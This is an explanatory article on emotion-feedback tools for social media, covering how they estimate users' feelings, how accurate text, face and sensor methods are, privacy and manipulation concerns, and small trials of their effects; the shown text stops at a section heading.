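# Emotion recognition feedback and mood monitoring on social media: benefits, privacy costs and risks of manipulation

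## What are emotion-feedback tools for social media?

Emotion-feedback tools are programs that estimate the emotions people encounter, express or feel on social media and show them the result. Some colour posts in a feed according to their emotional language. Others photograph the user's face through a webcam and report which sites or posts were on screen when the user smiled or frowned. With a related kind of tool, users log their own moods and can later compare them with their viewing history. Researchers, hobbyists and small companies have made most of these tools so far, and few have got beyond a prototype or test version.

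Emotion-feedback tools are meant to help people notice how social media content affects them. Someone can feel tense or flat after an hour on a feed without knowing which posts caused it. Britain Taylor founded ShuffleMe, an Indiana startup, after losing three friends to suicide. On Product Hunt's *ShuffleMe* page, Taylor explained that tracking mood by hand had been inefficient and taking breaks from social media had not worked, so the tool would run while people scrolled. In *Tweet Moodifier*, Saldías and Picard (2019) asked users of a similar tool for Twitter why they had installed it. About a third wanted to understand their feed and how it affected them. One wrote, "I want to understand what material I am subconsciously ingesting."

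### Emotion, mood, valence and tone

An emotion is a fairly short response to something, such as anger at an insult. A mood lasts for hours or days and does not have to be about anything in particular. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Fear and grief both have negative valence, so a tool that measures only valence cannot tell them apart.

The difference between emotion and mood matters because a tool can reasonably link a flash of anger to the post on the screen, but a low mood may come from a bad night's sleep instead of the evening's posts. Makers of these tools do not always distinguish the two. ShuffleMe's publicity, for example, promises to find the content behind a "mood decline", though its webcam records momentary facial expressions.

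A post's tone is the emotion expressed in its words or images, which may differ from what the reader feels. A fan's furious post about a lost match, for example, can please a supporter of the rival team. Džubur and Pejović, at the University of Ljubljana, studied how much on-screen text reveals about the reader's feelings. Their app logged the text on 12 people's phones for two weeks and collected 787 reports of how they felt. Large language models given the text had only limited success in predicting the reports. The study was small, but it gives reason not to treat a count of gloomy posts as a measure of the reader's mood. Tone labels can also be crude descriptions of the posts themselves. Saldías and Picard acknowledge that their "negative" label covers both hate speech and compassionate expressions of grief.

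### Origins in affective computing

The idea of showing people a computer's reading of their emotions goes back to Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the MIT Media Lab. Picard's 1995 technical report, *Affective Computing*, defined a new field as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Much of the report describes computers that adapt to their users, such as a piano teacher that slows down when the pupil is frustrated and making mistakes. In a short passage on what Picard called affective symmetry, the report also proposes that a computer that reads emotions should show people what it is reading. Picard drew this idea from early videophone experiments at Bell Labs, where Picard and colleagues had liked seeing the picture of themselves that the other side saw. Such feedback would help engineers find errors, and would help people whose expressions are often misunderstood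 and who rarely get precise feedback about this.

"Reading" is a loose word here. In a 1997 book chapter, *Recognizing and Expressing Affect*, Picard cautioned that only the person having a feeling can fully recognise it. Other people and computers have to infer it from expressions and behaviour. Every tool in this field relies on this kind of inference, and the next section covers how often it is right.

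### The four steps

Most of the tools collect a signal, estimate an emotion from it, link the estimate to some content, and then respond.

BrowZen, a hobby project by the programmer Nick Bild, estimates which emotions a person shows on each website they visit. In *BrowZen*, Bild describes how a webcam attached to a small Nvidia computer periodically photographs the user. A neural network gives each picture one of seven labels: angry, disgust, fear, happy, sad, surprise or neutral. The program stores the label with the date and time and deletes the picture. Another script matches these times to the browser's history, counts how often each label occurred on each website, and shows the user the totals on a dashboard. Everything runs on the user's own hardware. Because the totals are for whole websites, they can suggest that Twitter makes someone angry, but not which accounts or posts are responsible.

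Affective Network, a Chrome extension from the MIT Media Lab, analyses the text of tweets and does not measure the reader. According to Saldias, in *Affective Network*, it classifies tweets with happy or surprising language as positive, those with sad, angry or disgusted language as negative, and the rest as neutral. Other researchers developed the classifier. To avoid labelling tweets by hand, they removed the smileys and frowning faces from a large set of tweets and trained a model to predict the missing symbol from the remaining words.

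A tool of this kind can easily link an estimate to content because the estimate is about the post itself. Tools that measure the user have to rely on timing. Jaques's *SmileTracker* describes another MIT system, which saves a photo and a screenshot whenever the webcam detects a smile, so that the user can later see what may have prompted it. The screenshot shows what was on the screen at that moment, but the user may have been reacting to something else, such as a comment from someone in the room.

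These tools differ most in how they respond to the emotions they detect. Saldías and Picard tested a version of Affective Network, called Tweet Moodifier, that put a green border around positive tweets and a red border around negative ones. Users could also choose to see only positive or only negative tweets, and could correct labels they thought were wrong. Anyone who stayed in the negative-only view for more than 15 minutes got a blinking pop-up, which went away when they restored the normal feed.

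That pop-up resembles a break prompt, though it asked people to leave a filter rather than Twitter itself. Prompts that respond to an estimated feeling are still mostly a research idea. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) point out that existing tools against phone overuse respond to behaviour, such as time spent in an app, but not to the person's inner state. Platforms' timed reminders work the same way.

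### An evening's scrolling

Suppose Leila has two of these tools on her laptop. One colours the borders of posts by tone, and the other uses her webcam to label her facial expression. She opens a social media site and smiles at a friend's holiday pictures, and the webcam tool records "happy". Then she reads an argument about a local election, where most of the posts have red borders, and frowns. The webcam tool correctly records "angry".

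Later she finds a tribute to a teacher who has died, with memories from dozens of former pupils. It also has red borders, and the tool labels her expression "sad", though she is glad to have read it. When she squints at the small print of a recipe, the tool mislabels her expression as anger. Then her brother rings and makes her laugh while the election argument is back on the screen, so the tool adds "happy" to that post's record.

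The next morning, Leila's dashboard lists the election argument and the recipe under "angry". She recognises the argument, remembers how she felt, and mutes the person who started it, but she ignores the recipe. If she had followed the labels alone, she might have muted the teacher's old pupils as well. A tool that suggested a break after a second "angry" label would have interrupted her while she was planning dinner.

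The feedback was useful to her, but mainly as a reminder. She had to supply the context herself, and someone who remembered the evening less well or trusted the software more could have drawn the wrong conclusion from the same dashboard.

### Who runs the tool, and what it measures

It matters where a tool estimates the user's emotions. BrowZen runs on the user's own machine and sends no data elsewhere. ShuffleMe relied on an outside company. Inside INdiana Business' *ShuffleMe Uncovering How Social Media Can Impact Mood* reported that its webcam software switched on when the user opened a social media site and off when the user left. The software matched facial expressions to a database, calculated an average daily emotional score and listed the content that it linked to a decline. Taylor said that the startup deleted the camera and browsing data from its server once it had the score, so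 the data did reach the server. The company later turned to therapists and doctors, who could give the software to patients and discuss the results with them. That arrangement reveals the user's reactions to at least one more person.

Affective Network falls in between, because the extension runs in the user's browser but gets its labels from a classifier on someone else's server.

A platform could also run such a tool itself. Rana el Kaliouby, then chief executive of the face-analysis company Affectiva, suggested this at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2019. *This App Tells You When You're Mean*, in The Atlantic, describes how a service such as Twitter or Instagram would tell authors how their readers had reacted, with a message like "You just upset 10,000 people." Likes and hearts give authors feedback only from readers who choose to press a button. Front-facing phone cameras could pick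 up everyone else's reactions, and the author might see a summary in emoji. Unlike the other designs, el Kaliouby's would require thousands of readers to let a platform analyse their faces to give feedback to someone else, the author.

Emotion-feedback tools can also use signals other than camera images and post text. The simplest is self-report. *EmoTrack* (Zhang, 2026) describes an app in which users record their mood and upload their YouTube history. ChatGPT sorts the videos into categories, and a report shows the categories beside the moods. Ahmed and colleagues gave 21 people an $80 smartwatch for a week and tried to predict, from the watch and phone logs, which social media sessions they would regret. Adding the watch data improved the predictions only slightly over phone logs alone. *How Do You Feel Online?* (Ruensuk, Cheon and colleagues, 2021) used a phone's built-in sensors to detect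 passing emotions from people's behaviour while they browsed. The text-based dashboard in *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025) gives people feedback on the tone of their own and others' messages.

Behaviour is the easiest data for a platform to collect, because it already records scrolling and viewing. In *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025) designed a system that infers users' emotions from these records and changes their recommendations accordingly.

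| Design | Signal | Who runs it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoTrack | Mood logged by hand | Outside developer | Report on moods and videos |
| Affective Network | Text of posts | User's browser, with an outside classifier | Coloured borders and filters |
| BrowZen | Webcam | User's own device | Dashboard of websites |
| ShuffleMe | Webcam | Outside company | Daily score and list of posts |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Smartwatch and phone logs | Researchers | None yet; a prediction of regret |
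| Jain and colleagues | Scrolling, viewing and interactions | Platform | Different recommendations |
| El Kaliouby's proposal | Readers' faces | Platform | Summary of reactions for the author |

### What still operates

Very few emotion-feedback tools are in regular use. ShuffleMe is the closest to a surviving product. At the time of the Inside INdiana Business report, about 120 practitioners and 2,000 students were testing it. In June 2026 the Chrome Web Store still listed the ShuffleMe extension as a beta, with 22 users and no update since 9 March 2023. That count may leave out some early testers, who got the software from the company's website, but there is no sign of growth.

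Affective Network's project page was still online in September 2026 and invited visitors to try the extension, but it gives no indication that the extension works on X (formerly Twitter). The tested version ran only in Chrome on a desktop computer and handled only English. Bild has published BrowZen, which Hackaday covered in February 2021, only as a set of files that a person with the right hardware could run, not as a packaged release. EmoTrack was a student's dissertation project with 13 test users. El Kaliouby's idea was never built. Affectiva tried to launch its own consumer service but closed it for lack of traction.

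Affectiva had more success with advertisers. Its software analysed viewers' faces during an advert, and clients used the moment-by-moment results to shorten the advert or change when the brand appeared, el Kaliouby told MIT News.

### One estimate, different uses

The technology thus found paying customers among companies that wanted to measure people's feelings, although it had failed to attract the public as a way to observe their own. Both uses rely on much the same data, which link a person at a given moment to some content and a probable feeling. Whoever holds the data can use them. If Leila learns that election arguments make her angry, she can mute them. A platform with the same record might find that anger keeps her commenting. If its ranking system, the software that chooses and orders the posts she sees, aims to increase engagement, it could then show her more arguments.

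A platform could also use the record for her benefit. The system that Jain and colleagues designed ranks posts for engagement on ordinary days. When a user's estimated state has been negative for about three days, a different program takes over, which is rewarded for emotional recovery as well as engagement. The user plays no active part, because the estimate goes to the recommender, which acts on it. The researchers tested the system on 1,000 simulated users and assigned their emotions by rule, counting a lot of scrolling with little viewing as stress, so the results cannot show whether it would make real people feel better.

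In July 2014, the artist Lauren McCarthy made *Facebook Mood Manipulator*, a browser extension that let users choose how they wanted to feel and filtered their Facebook feeds to match. It used the same word-counting software as a study that Facebook had just published with researchers from Cornell University on how emotions spread through its news feed. The Next Web's *Subject yourself to Facebook’s controversial emotion experiment with this Chrome plugin* (2014) lists the extension's settings as positive, emotional, aggressive and open.

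In 1995, Picard wrote that malicious manipulation might be the worst outcome of computers that recognise and induce emotions, but was not much troubled by it, noting that cinema, music, marketing and politics already manipulated emotions for good and bad purposes. The comparison is imperfect because a film is the same for everyone in the cinema, whereas a platform that records each person's reactions can choose what to show that person next.

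## How well can software tell what a person feels?

Software can often identify the emotion that most people would see in a short text. It is much less accurate about what a particular person feels, whether that person wrote the post or is reading it. Published accuracy scores cover both tasks, so a high score means little without knowing whose feeling the software was estimating and where the correct answers used for scoring came from.

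### A post's tone, its author and its reader

Suppose Tom posts a photo of an empty house with the words "Handed over the keys today. New chapter!" The tone is cheerful, but Tom sold the house because of a divorce and feels miserable. His friend Leila, who has spent two years trying to buy a home, feels envious when she reads the post. A program that labels it "joy" correctly identifies the tone but not what Tom or Leila feels.

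Most text tools estimate tone, which is fairly easy to check because several people can label the same post and compare their answers. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to detect emotions in more than 30 languages. Entrants had to identify the emotion "most people believe the speaker might have felt". Fluent speakers labelled the texts, and an emotion counted as present if at least two of them chose it and its average intensity was high enough.

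The best English system had a macro F1 score of 0.823 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score falls when a system misses emotions or reports ones that are absent, and it gives rare emotions as much weight as common ones. A score of 0.823 is high, but it measures how well the system agreed with onlookers rather than with the writers' own reports of what they felt.

A tone detector also gives a post the same label no matter who reads it. If Leila envies Tom and another friend is pleased for him, that label will be wrong about how at least one of them feels, even if it describes the post accurately.

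### Where the right answers come from

Researchers check estimates against actors' poses, outside raters' labels or people's own reports. The usual choice depends on the signal.

| Signal | What the software measures | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words and their context | Outside raters; sometimes the author's report |
| Face | Movements of the brows, eyes and mouth | Poses, outside raters or self-report |
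| Voice | Pitch, loudness, pace and pauses | Actors' recordings or outside raters |
| Skin conductance and heart rate | Sweating and heartbeats | Self-report, or the emotion a film or task was supposed to cause |
| Phone behaviour | Typing, scrolling, app use and movement | Self-report in short questionnaires |

Poses are convenient because the researcher knows which emotion the actor was trying to show, but they mainly capture people's beliefs about expressions. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on faces and found that poses were much closer to the textbook scowl or pout than the faces people make spontaneously. Software that does well on posed pictures may therefore do badly on someone looking at a phone.

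Outside raters can label large collections cheaply, but their agreement doesn't prove they are right. Ten people may all think Tom is happy when he is not.

Self-report is the most relevant check for a tool that tells people how a feed affects them. But people do not always notice their feelings, and some have great difficulty putting them into words. Barrett and colleagues point out that there is no independent measure of emotion, since every test of an emotional state relies on somebody's judgement at some point.

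Researchers also have no agreed list of emotions for software to report. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* describes continuing disputes over whether emotions are separate categories or lie along continuous dimensions, and how many categories or dimensions there are. Proposals range from two dimensions to 27. The two most widely accepted dimensions are valence and arousal (how activated or calm a person feels). Choosing among seven labels is easier than choosing among 28, so scores from programs that use different numbers of labels are not directly comparable.

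### What text reveals about its author

The simplest text method uses a list that gives each word an emotional score, then averages the scores over a post. It needs little computing power and is easy to inspect, but a basic version counts the "happy" in "not happy" as positive. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and can take the surrounding words into account. A large language model needs little or no task-specific training, because a developer can describe the labels in a prompt and add a few examples.

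The competition SemEval-2026 Task 2 tested such methods against self-reports. Over several years, US service-industry workers had answered the question "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of feeling words, and had rated their own valence and arousal. The training data contained 2,764 entries from 137 people. The organisers' baseline, a simple model built on BERT, an older language model, reached a correlation of 0.557 with the valence ratings and 0.299 with the arousal ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

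In *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Tee (2026) added scores from a word list to a trained classifier and achieved an average correlation of 0.547. The winning entry used GPT-5. In *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) report that this entry achieved correlations of 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal. Its valence estimates were off by an average of about 0.6 of a point on a five-point scale from 0 to 4.

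This is a good result for a difficult target, but the workers were answering a direct question about their feelings. People who share a joke or a news link give far fewer clues.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recruited 123 US social media users, who uploaded 729 of their own posts and labelled each with every emotion it expressed, choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six strangers and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled each post. Measured against the users' own labels, the language models had a macro F1 score of 0.40. Strangers who shared the user's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28.

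The models were better than human strangers but far from reliable. Part of the gap between 0.40 here and 0.823 in the English competition comes from the longer list of emotions. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but the strangers' low scores suggest that many posts do not contain enough information to identify the emotion. The people who wrote the posts were also labelling what the posts expressed, which leaves out feelings they had hidden, so Tom might well have ticked "joy".

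### What a post reveals about its reader

The tone of a post often differs from how readers react to it. For *Persona-E²*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to read 3,111 short texts and say how each made them feel. A separate classifier labelled the tone. Among the social media texts, 81.6% of those with a neutral tone and 59.35% of those with a positive tone drew a mostly negative reaction. Among stories of everyday life, 43.3% of those with a negative tone drew a mostly positive reaction. Because the mismatch occurs in both directions, a developer could not fix a tone detector just by making all its estimates more negative.

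The mismatch on an ordinary feed is probably smaller than these percentages. The researchers chose texts likely to provoke strong and varied reactions, the tone classifier made mistakes, and the readers were all university-educated and aged 18 to 25.

Yang and colleagues also asked language models to predict the reactions, using texts where personality made a clear difference. GPT-5.1 chose the right emotion out of seven for 18% to 27% of the social media texts, depending on the prompt, compared with about 14% for random guessing. The test was deliberately hard, but it resembles the task of a tool meant to predict how a post will affect a particular user rather than the average user.

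Hu and Collier (2025), in *iNews*, measured how much a person's emotional reaction depends on the post itself. They showed 2,899 Facebook posts from British news outlets to 291 people in the UK, with about five people rating each post. The post alone explained 13.1% of the variation in arousal, and the post and the reader together explained 31.7%. Even a perfect tool that looked only at the post could therefore not make predictions that correlated with individual readers' arousal by more than about 0.36, the square root of 0.131. Readers agreed much more about valence, so a tool has a better chance of telling pleasant posts from unpleasant ones than of predicting which posts will agitate a particular person.

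Models that also process images face the same difficulty. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) tests separately for the emotion that material expresses and the emotion it evokes. One specialised model, Emotion-Qwen, scored 0.66 on the valence of expressed emotions and 0.48 on the valence of evoked ones. It scored lower on the arousal of expressed emotions (0.43) than of evoked ones (0.56), so skill at one task evidently does not guarantee skill at the other.

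### The case against reading emotions from faces

A webcam tool measures the user directly, by detecting facial movements and inferring emotions from them. Detection works well in good conditions. According to Barrett and colleagues, software agreed with trained human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, front-facing, posed pictures. In a 2017 contest with everyday images, accuracy fell below 83%.

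Their main objection is to the second step. A scowl is a movement of the face, while anger is a guess about its cause. They set four conditions for treating a scowl as a sign of anger:

- **Reliability:** angry people usually scowl.
- **Specificity:** people seldom scowl when they are not angry.
- **Generalisability:** both of these hold across situations and cultures.
- **Validity:** the person who scowls really is angry.

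The evidence that people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion is weak. Barrett and colleagues cite a statistical summary of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in about 19% of emotional episodes, and the correlation between the intensity of the face and the measured emotion was 0.32. Both figures show a real connection, but a tool that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most of it. Most studies did not report how often the same face appeared without the emotion, so evidence on specificity is scarce.

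People may also smile for an audience. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 smiled with the raised cheeks and wrinkled eyes that supposedly mark genuine happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. Webcam tools usually record people who are alone, and someone can enjoy a video without moving their face much.

Professional actors do not consistently make the textbook facial expression for an emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. People also judged the emotions in the photographs differently when they read the scenarios.

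Barrett and colleagues argue that a facial configuration alone is not a reliable sign of a particular emotion, although they do not deny that faces carry information. A dashboard with a column headed "angry" treats the configuration as a reliable sign.

### Voice, body signals and phone use

Voice software looks for patterns in pitch, loudness, pace and pauses. Developers often train it on actors' recordings, which raises the same doubt as training on posed faces. The software could analyse a voice message or a call, but most people don't speak while scrolling.

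Skin conductance sensors pass a tiny current through the skin, which conducts better when a person sweats. Wearables usually measure heart rate by shining light into the skin and tracking changes in blood flow. These readings can be accurate without revealing an emotion, because a frightening video, an exciting goal and a flight of stairs can all raise the heart rate.

Barrett and colleagues cite summaries of hundreds of experiments that found no set of bodily changes specific to any one emotion. In anger, for example, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same. Individual studies often find patterns that distinguish emotions, but the patterns differ between studies, even when the methods are the same. This may help explain why Ahmed and colleagues' smartwatch data added so little to phone logs.

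Passive mood sensing uses data that a phone can collect without asking the user anything, such as typing speed, time spent in apps and movement. Researchers train a model to predict people's answers to short questionnaires from these data. This method suits moods better than a webcam does because it can follow someone for weeks. But the same behaviour can have many causes. Someone who scrolls a lot but views little may be stressed, as Jain and colleagues assumed, or bored, or looking for a particular post. Even on-screen text predicted mood poorly in Džubur and Pejović's study.

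A few recent answers from the user may work better than passive data. The 2026 competition also asked entrants to forecast how a person's feelings would change by the next entry. A baseline that used only the person's previous rating reached a correlation of 0.615 for valence, while one that also used the text reached 0.430. Hryhoryeva and colleagues submitted a system that did not use the text, and it reached 0.675. There were only 46 test cases, and part of the correlation arises because someone who has just given the lowest rating can only stay there or go up. Even so, a tool that occasionally asks users how they feel may reveal more about their feelings than one that analyses everything they write.

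### Context, several signals and personal calibration

Defenders of emotion recognition accept that a single facial expression is weak evidence, but argue that better methods can extract more information from it. The largest study on the defenders' side is *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024). Cowen works at Hume AI, which develops emotion-recognition software. The researchers collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, along with reports of how the videos made them feel. They looked for many kinds of expression instead of the six standard facial expressions.

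One person's facial expressions only weakly predicted the average feeling that a video evoked, with a correlation of 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When the researchers combined many people's expressions, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80. A tool would probably do worse in ordinary use, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively.

Averaging is useful to an advertiser who wants to know whether an advert amuses people, and it would also suit el Kaliouby's proposed feedback for authors. Leila's dashboard cannot benefit in the same way because it has only her face to analyse. Cowen and colleagues reject the idea that a facial movement is diagnostic of a feeling, and they found that about 70% of what expressions explained about reported feelings was specific to the individual. This gives some support to personal calibration, in which a tool learns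 how one user's face or writing relates to that user's own reports.

An example from the 2026 competition shows why calibration could help. One worker wrote "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful" and rated their valence 2, the middle of the scale. A language model given examples from other people estimated 4, the maximum. When given the worker's own earlier entries, it correctly estimated 2.

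The average gain was much smaller. Using 15 examples in each case, Hryhoryeva and colleagues got a correlation with valence of 0.647 from the person's own entries and 0.629 from other people's. Hu and Collier found that details such as a reader's age, politics and personality raised a model's accuracy in predicting arousal by up to 7%. With 32 of the reader's earlier ratings, the model predicted the exact rating on a seven-point scale 44.4% of the time. Calibration helps, but it requires users to supply many ratings or a lot of personal information.

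The actors' photographs suggest that context should also help. A tool that had detected the phone call from Leila's brother would not have attributed her laughter to an election argument, but detecting it would require monitoring her calls or listening to the room. Combining several signals can also reduce errors, provided they are not all misleading at once. The brother's joke might change her face, voice and heart rate together, so all three signals would support the same wrong explanation.

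### Unequal errors across groups

Average scores can hide large differences between groups. In the competition that Muhammad and colleagues organised, the best macro F1 scores were 0.823 for English, 0.461 for Yoruba, 0.386 for Swahili and 0.325 for Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. Language alone does not explain these gaps, because the texts also varied in difficulty. The highest score in any language, 0.926 for Hindi, came from sentences that were mostly written specially to be emotional. Swahili scored far below English despite having more labelled training texts (3,307 to 2,768), probably because the underlying language models had learned from much less Swahili.

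Face-reading software has similar problems. *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing* (Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues, 2024) summarises several audits. One found that software rated Black faces as angrier than white faces. Another found that software performed worse on people over 34 and tended to be worse at detecting movements around the eyes when people wore glasses. The same audit found that software recognised some parts of expressions better on Black faces, so the direction of the bias can vary. Some systems also identify joy and surprise better than anger, fear and sadness, which is a problem for a tool meant to detect distress.

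Howell and colleagues had volunteers use a commercial face reader in daily life for about a week and compare its labels with their own reports. Some of its mistakes recurred for the same person, which is worse than random error because repeated mistakes do not cancel out over time. If a program keeps mistaking someone's concentration for anger, a month of data will make the wrong result look more convincing.

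Culture affects both how strongly people show feelings and how others interpret them. When Cowen and colleagues applied a model trained on American faces to Japanese ones, its correlation with reported feelings was 0.01, no better than chance, so a product using the unadjusted model would have been useless in Japan. After they adjusted for the lower intensity of many Japanese expressions, the correlation rose to 0.67. That suggests the expressions had much the same meaning in both countries, though only 61 people took part in Japan.

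Researchers disagree about how far this similarity extends. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had very similar meanings across the cultures it compared. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study of a semi-nomadic people in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere perceive the same emotions in faces. Both studies concern what observers see in an expression, so neither can show that the person making it feels that emotion.

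### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if what it looks for is rare. Suppose Leila reads 200 posts in an evening and 10 of them distress her. Her detector flags 80% of the posts that distress her (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 80% of the others (its specificity), so it produces 8 correct alerts and 38 false ones. These figures are invented, and the accuracy rates are generous given how poorly models predicted individual readers' reactions in the studies above.

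The detector flags 8 of the 10 distressing posts and misses 2. Of the other 190 posts, it ignores 152 and wrongly flags 38. Leila therefore gets 46 alerts, of which 8 are right, or about 17%. The general formula is:

Share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The base rate is the proportion of posts that distress her, here 5%. The next table shows how the same detector performs at different base rates. The counts are averages over many evenings, so some include fractions of a post.

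| Distressing posts out of 200 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | 1.6 | 39.6 | 4% |
| 10 (5%) | 8 | 38 | 17% |
| 40 (20%) | 32 | 32 | 50% |
| 100 (50%) | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A developer who tests the detector on posts of which half are distressing could truthfully advertise that 80% of its alerts are right, even though more than 80% would be wrong on Leila's feed. Overall accuracy can also mislead. The detector classifies 160 of her 200 posts correctly (80%), but a program that never flagged anything would classify 190 correctly (95%) and be of no use to her.

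When distress is rare, better specificity helps most. If the detector caught all 10 distressing posts but still wrongly flagged 38 others, only 21% of its alerts would be right. If it still caught 8 but had 95% specificity, it would raise 9.5 false alerts on average, and 46% of its alerts would be right. Requiring two detectors to agree would have almost the same effect if each had 80% sensitivity and specificity and their errors were independent, but the pair would catch only 6.4 of the 10 distressing posts on average.

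The base rate also differs between people and changes over time. In the weeks after a bereavement, posts may upset Leila far more often than usual, so more of her alerts will be right even though the software hasn't changed. To judge how far to trust an alert, she and the developer need to know roughly how often posts distress her, and the simplest way to find out is to ask her.

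## What happens when people are shown a reading of their emotions?

People who see a reading of their emotions sometimes change what they write or revise their own account of how they feel, but neither change shows that they feel better. The trials on social media were small and short, and none found an improvement in wellbeing. Laboratory studies also show that a label can alter the self-reports researchers would normally use to check it, and that some people will believe even a meter that moves at random.

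### Statistics on one's own tweets

Saldías and Picard ran one of the earliest trials, using an extension called Tweet Moodifier. The MIT Media Lab advertised it on its social media accounts for two weeks, and the researchers studied 55 people who then used it for at least seven days. All 55 could colour or filter the tweets in their feeds. The researchers randomly chose 24 to also get statistics on the tone of the tweets they wrote, while 28 did not get them. The other three had protected accounts, so the researchers analysed only their survey answers. For comparison, the researchers tracked 5,089 accounts that the participants followed.

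The table gives the average share of tweets with each tone in the week before the trial and the week of the trial.

| Group | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw statistics on their own tweets (24) | 34.7% → 16.9% | 62.8% → 79.7% | 2.5% → 3.4% |
| Saw no statistics (28) | 27.8% → 31.9% | 69.4% → 64.3% | 2.8% → 3.8% |
| Accounts they followed (5,089) | 30.3% → 28.2% | 64.1% → 65.9% | 5.7% → 5.9% |

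In this trial, people who saw statistics about their own tweets posted far fewer positive tweets and far more neutral ones. The tweets of those who saw only the tone of their feeds did not change significantly.

The researchers had not told participants that changes in their tweeting would be measured, so people were probably not trying to please them. Chance could still explain part of the result. Participants posted only about 11 tweets each, so a single tweet could shift someone's percentages by nine points. During the trial week, the differences between the two groups had p-values of 0.046 for positive tweets and 0.048 for neutral ones, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the statistics had no effect.) The two differences are hardly separate findings, because almost every tweet that wasn't positive was neutral.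 The group with statistics had also been more positive than the other group before the trial, so some of its fall in positive tweets may have been a return to normal.

Neutral tweets are not obviously an improvement either. Saldías and Picard write that sharing negative feelings can be healthy, and that people need social media to discuss injustice. Negative tweets did not fall in this trial, and the statistics may only have made people self-conscious about sounding cheerful.

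Only 28 people completed the surveys both before and after the trial. On a scale from 1 to 100, their average confidence that they knew the main tone of their own tweets rose from 52.7 to 70.8. The share who identified it correctly rose from 41% to 50%, and for the tweets of people they followed, from 42% to 58%. They also came to believe more strongly that Twitter influenced their mood. They may have discovered this by using the extension, but the extension was built on that assumption and may have persuaded them of it. The surveys had no comparison group without the extension.

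The trial found no evidence that wellbeing changed. The same 28 people filled in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, and averaged about 5.6 both times. Saldías and Picard conclude that they can neither support nor reject the idea that the tool helps. The questionnaire asks about the past two weeks, so the second answers partly covered the time before participants installed the extension. The participants had also chosen to try such a tool and kept it for a week, and they turned on its coloured or filtered views only about a quarter of the times they used Twitter.

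### Feedback during an argument

Su, Zierau and colleagues tested whether a dashboard of emotions would make online arguments less hostile in *Emotionally Aware Moderation*. They report 211 participants across three studies. In the first, 41 people reacted more strongly to a discussion of abortion than to ones about television or vegetarianism, so the researchers used abortion as the topic of the later studies. In the second, 67 people wrote a reply about abortion, rated the emotions in the discussion and then rewrote the reply. The new versions had lower scores for sadness, but the researchers had asked for a version suitable for a social discussion, and that request alone could have produced the change.

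The main experiment's analysis included 103 people. They read a comment from a user called Eva, who said that abortion was always morally wrong, and each wrote a reply. A control group of 39 got no feedback, 28 could see an analysis of Eva's emotions, and 36 could see an analysis of the emotions in their own draft. The dashboard showed percentages for anger, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness along with advice, so the experiment tested the reading and the advice together. The advice encouraged people who saw Eva's emotions to make her less emotional, and people who saw their own to write something more balanced.

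Replies from people who saw Eva's emotions contained less hate speech than the control group's, according to an automatic classifier (p = 0.026). Only women's hate speech fell. Men's rose slightly, but each of these two groups had only eight men, too few to show how men in general would respond. In the group that saw their own emotions, hate speech again fell only among women. The classifier specialised in detecting hatred of women and immigrants, so it may have missed other kinds of abuse.

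The people who saw Eva's emotions also used the word "you" about twice as often as the control group, which fits the advice to respond to her. One participant described trying to phrase a reply so that Eva might actually hear it. Yet they rated Eva's emotions much as the control group did. If the dashboard made them more civil, it apparently did so without changing how they thought she felt.

On average, people who saw either kind of feedback used more negative language than the control group, but none of the overall differences was statistically significant. Average sadness scores were 14.1% in the control group, 22.1% among people who saw Eva's emotions and 20.2% among those who saw their own. Anger scores were 6.6%, 7.4% and 10.9% respectively. Among women who saw Eva's emotions, sadness was significantly higher and happiness significantly lower than among women in the control group. The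 researchers made dozens of comparisons, so a few would probably have looked significant by chance.

People's replies did not always match the feelings they reported. Those who saw Eva's emotions reported fewer negative feelings of their own than the control group, even though their replies scored as sadder. Among those who saw their own emotions, women reported more negative feelings and men fewer. These differences were not significant either.

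All these comparisons are weaker because the researchers excluded 58 of the 161 people recruited for the main experiment, who could not correctly recall whether they had received extra information and what kind. This removed 35% of the control group, 44% of the people who saw Eva's emotions and 29% of those who saw their own. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the people who remained in each group may have differed in how closely they paid attention. The results are also weak evidence about a real platform, where many users would ignore the dashboard or forget it.

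### Lowering a "fear" score by deleting a word

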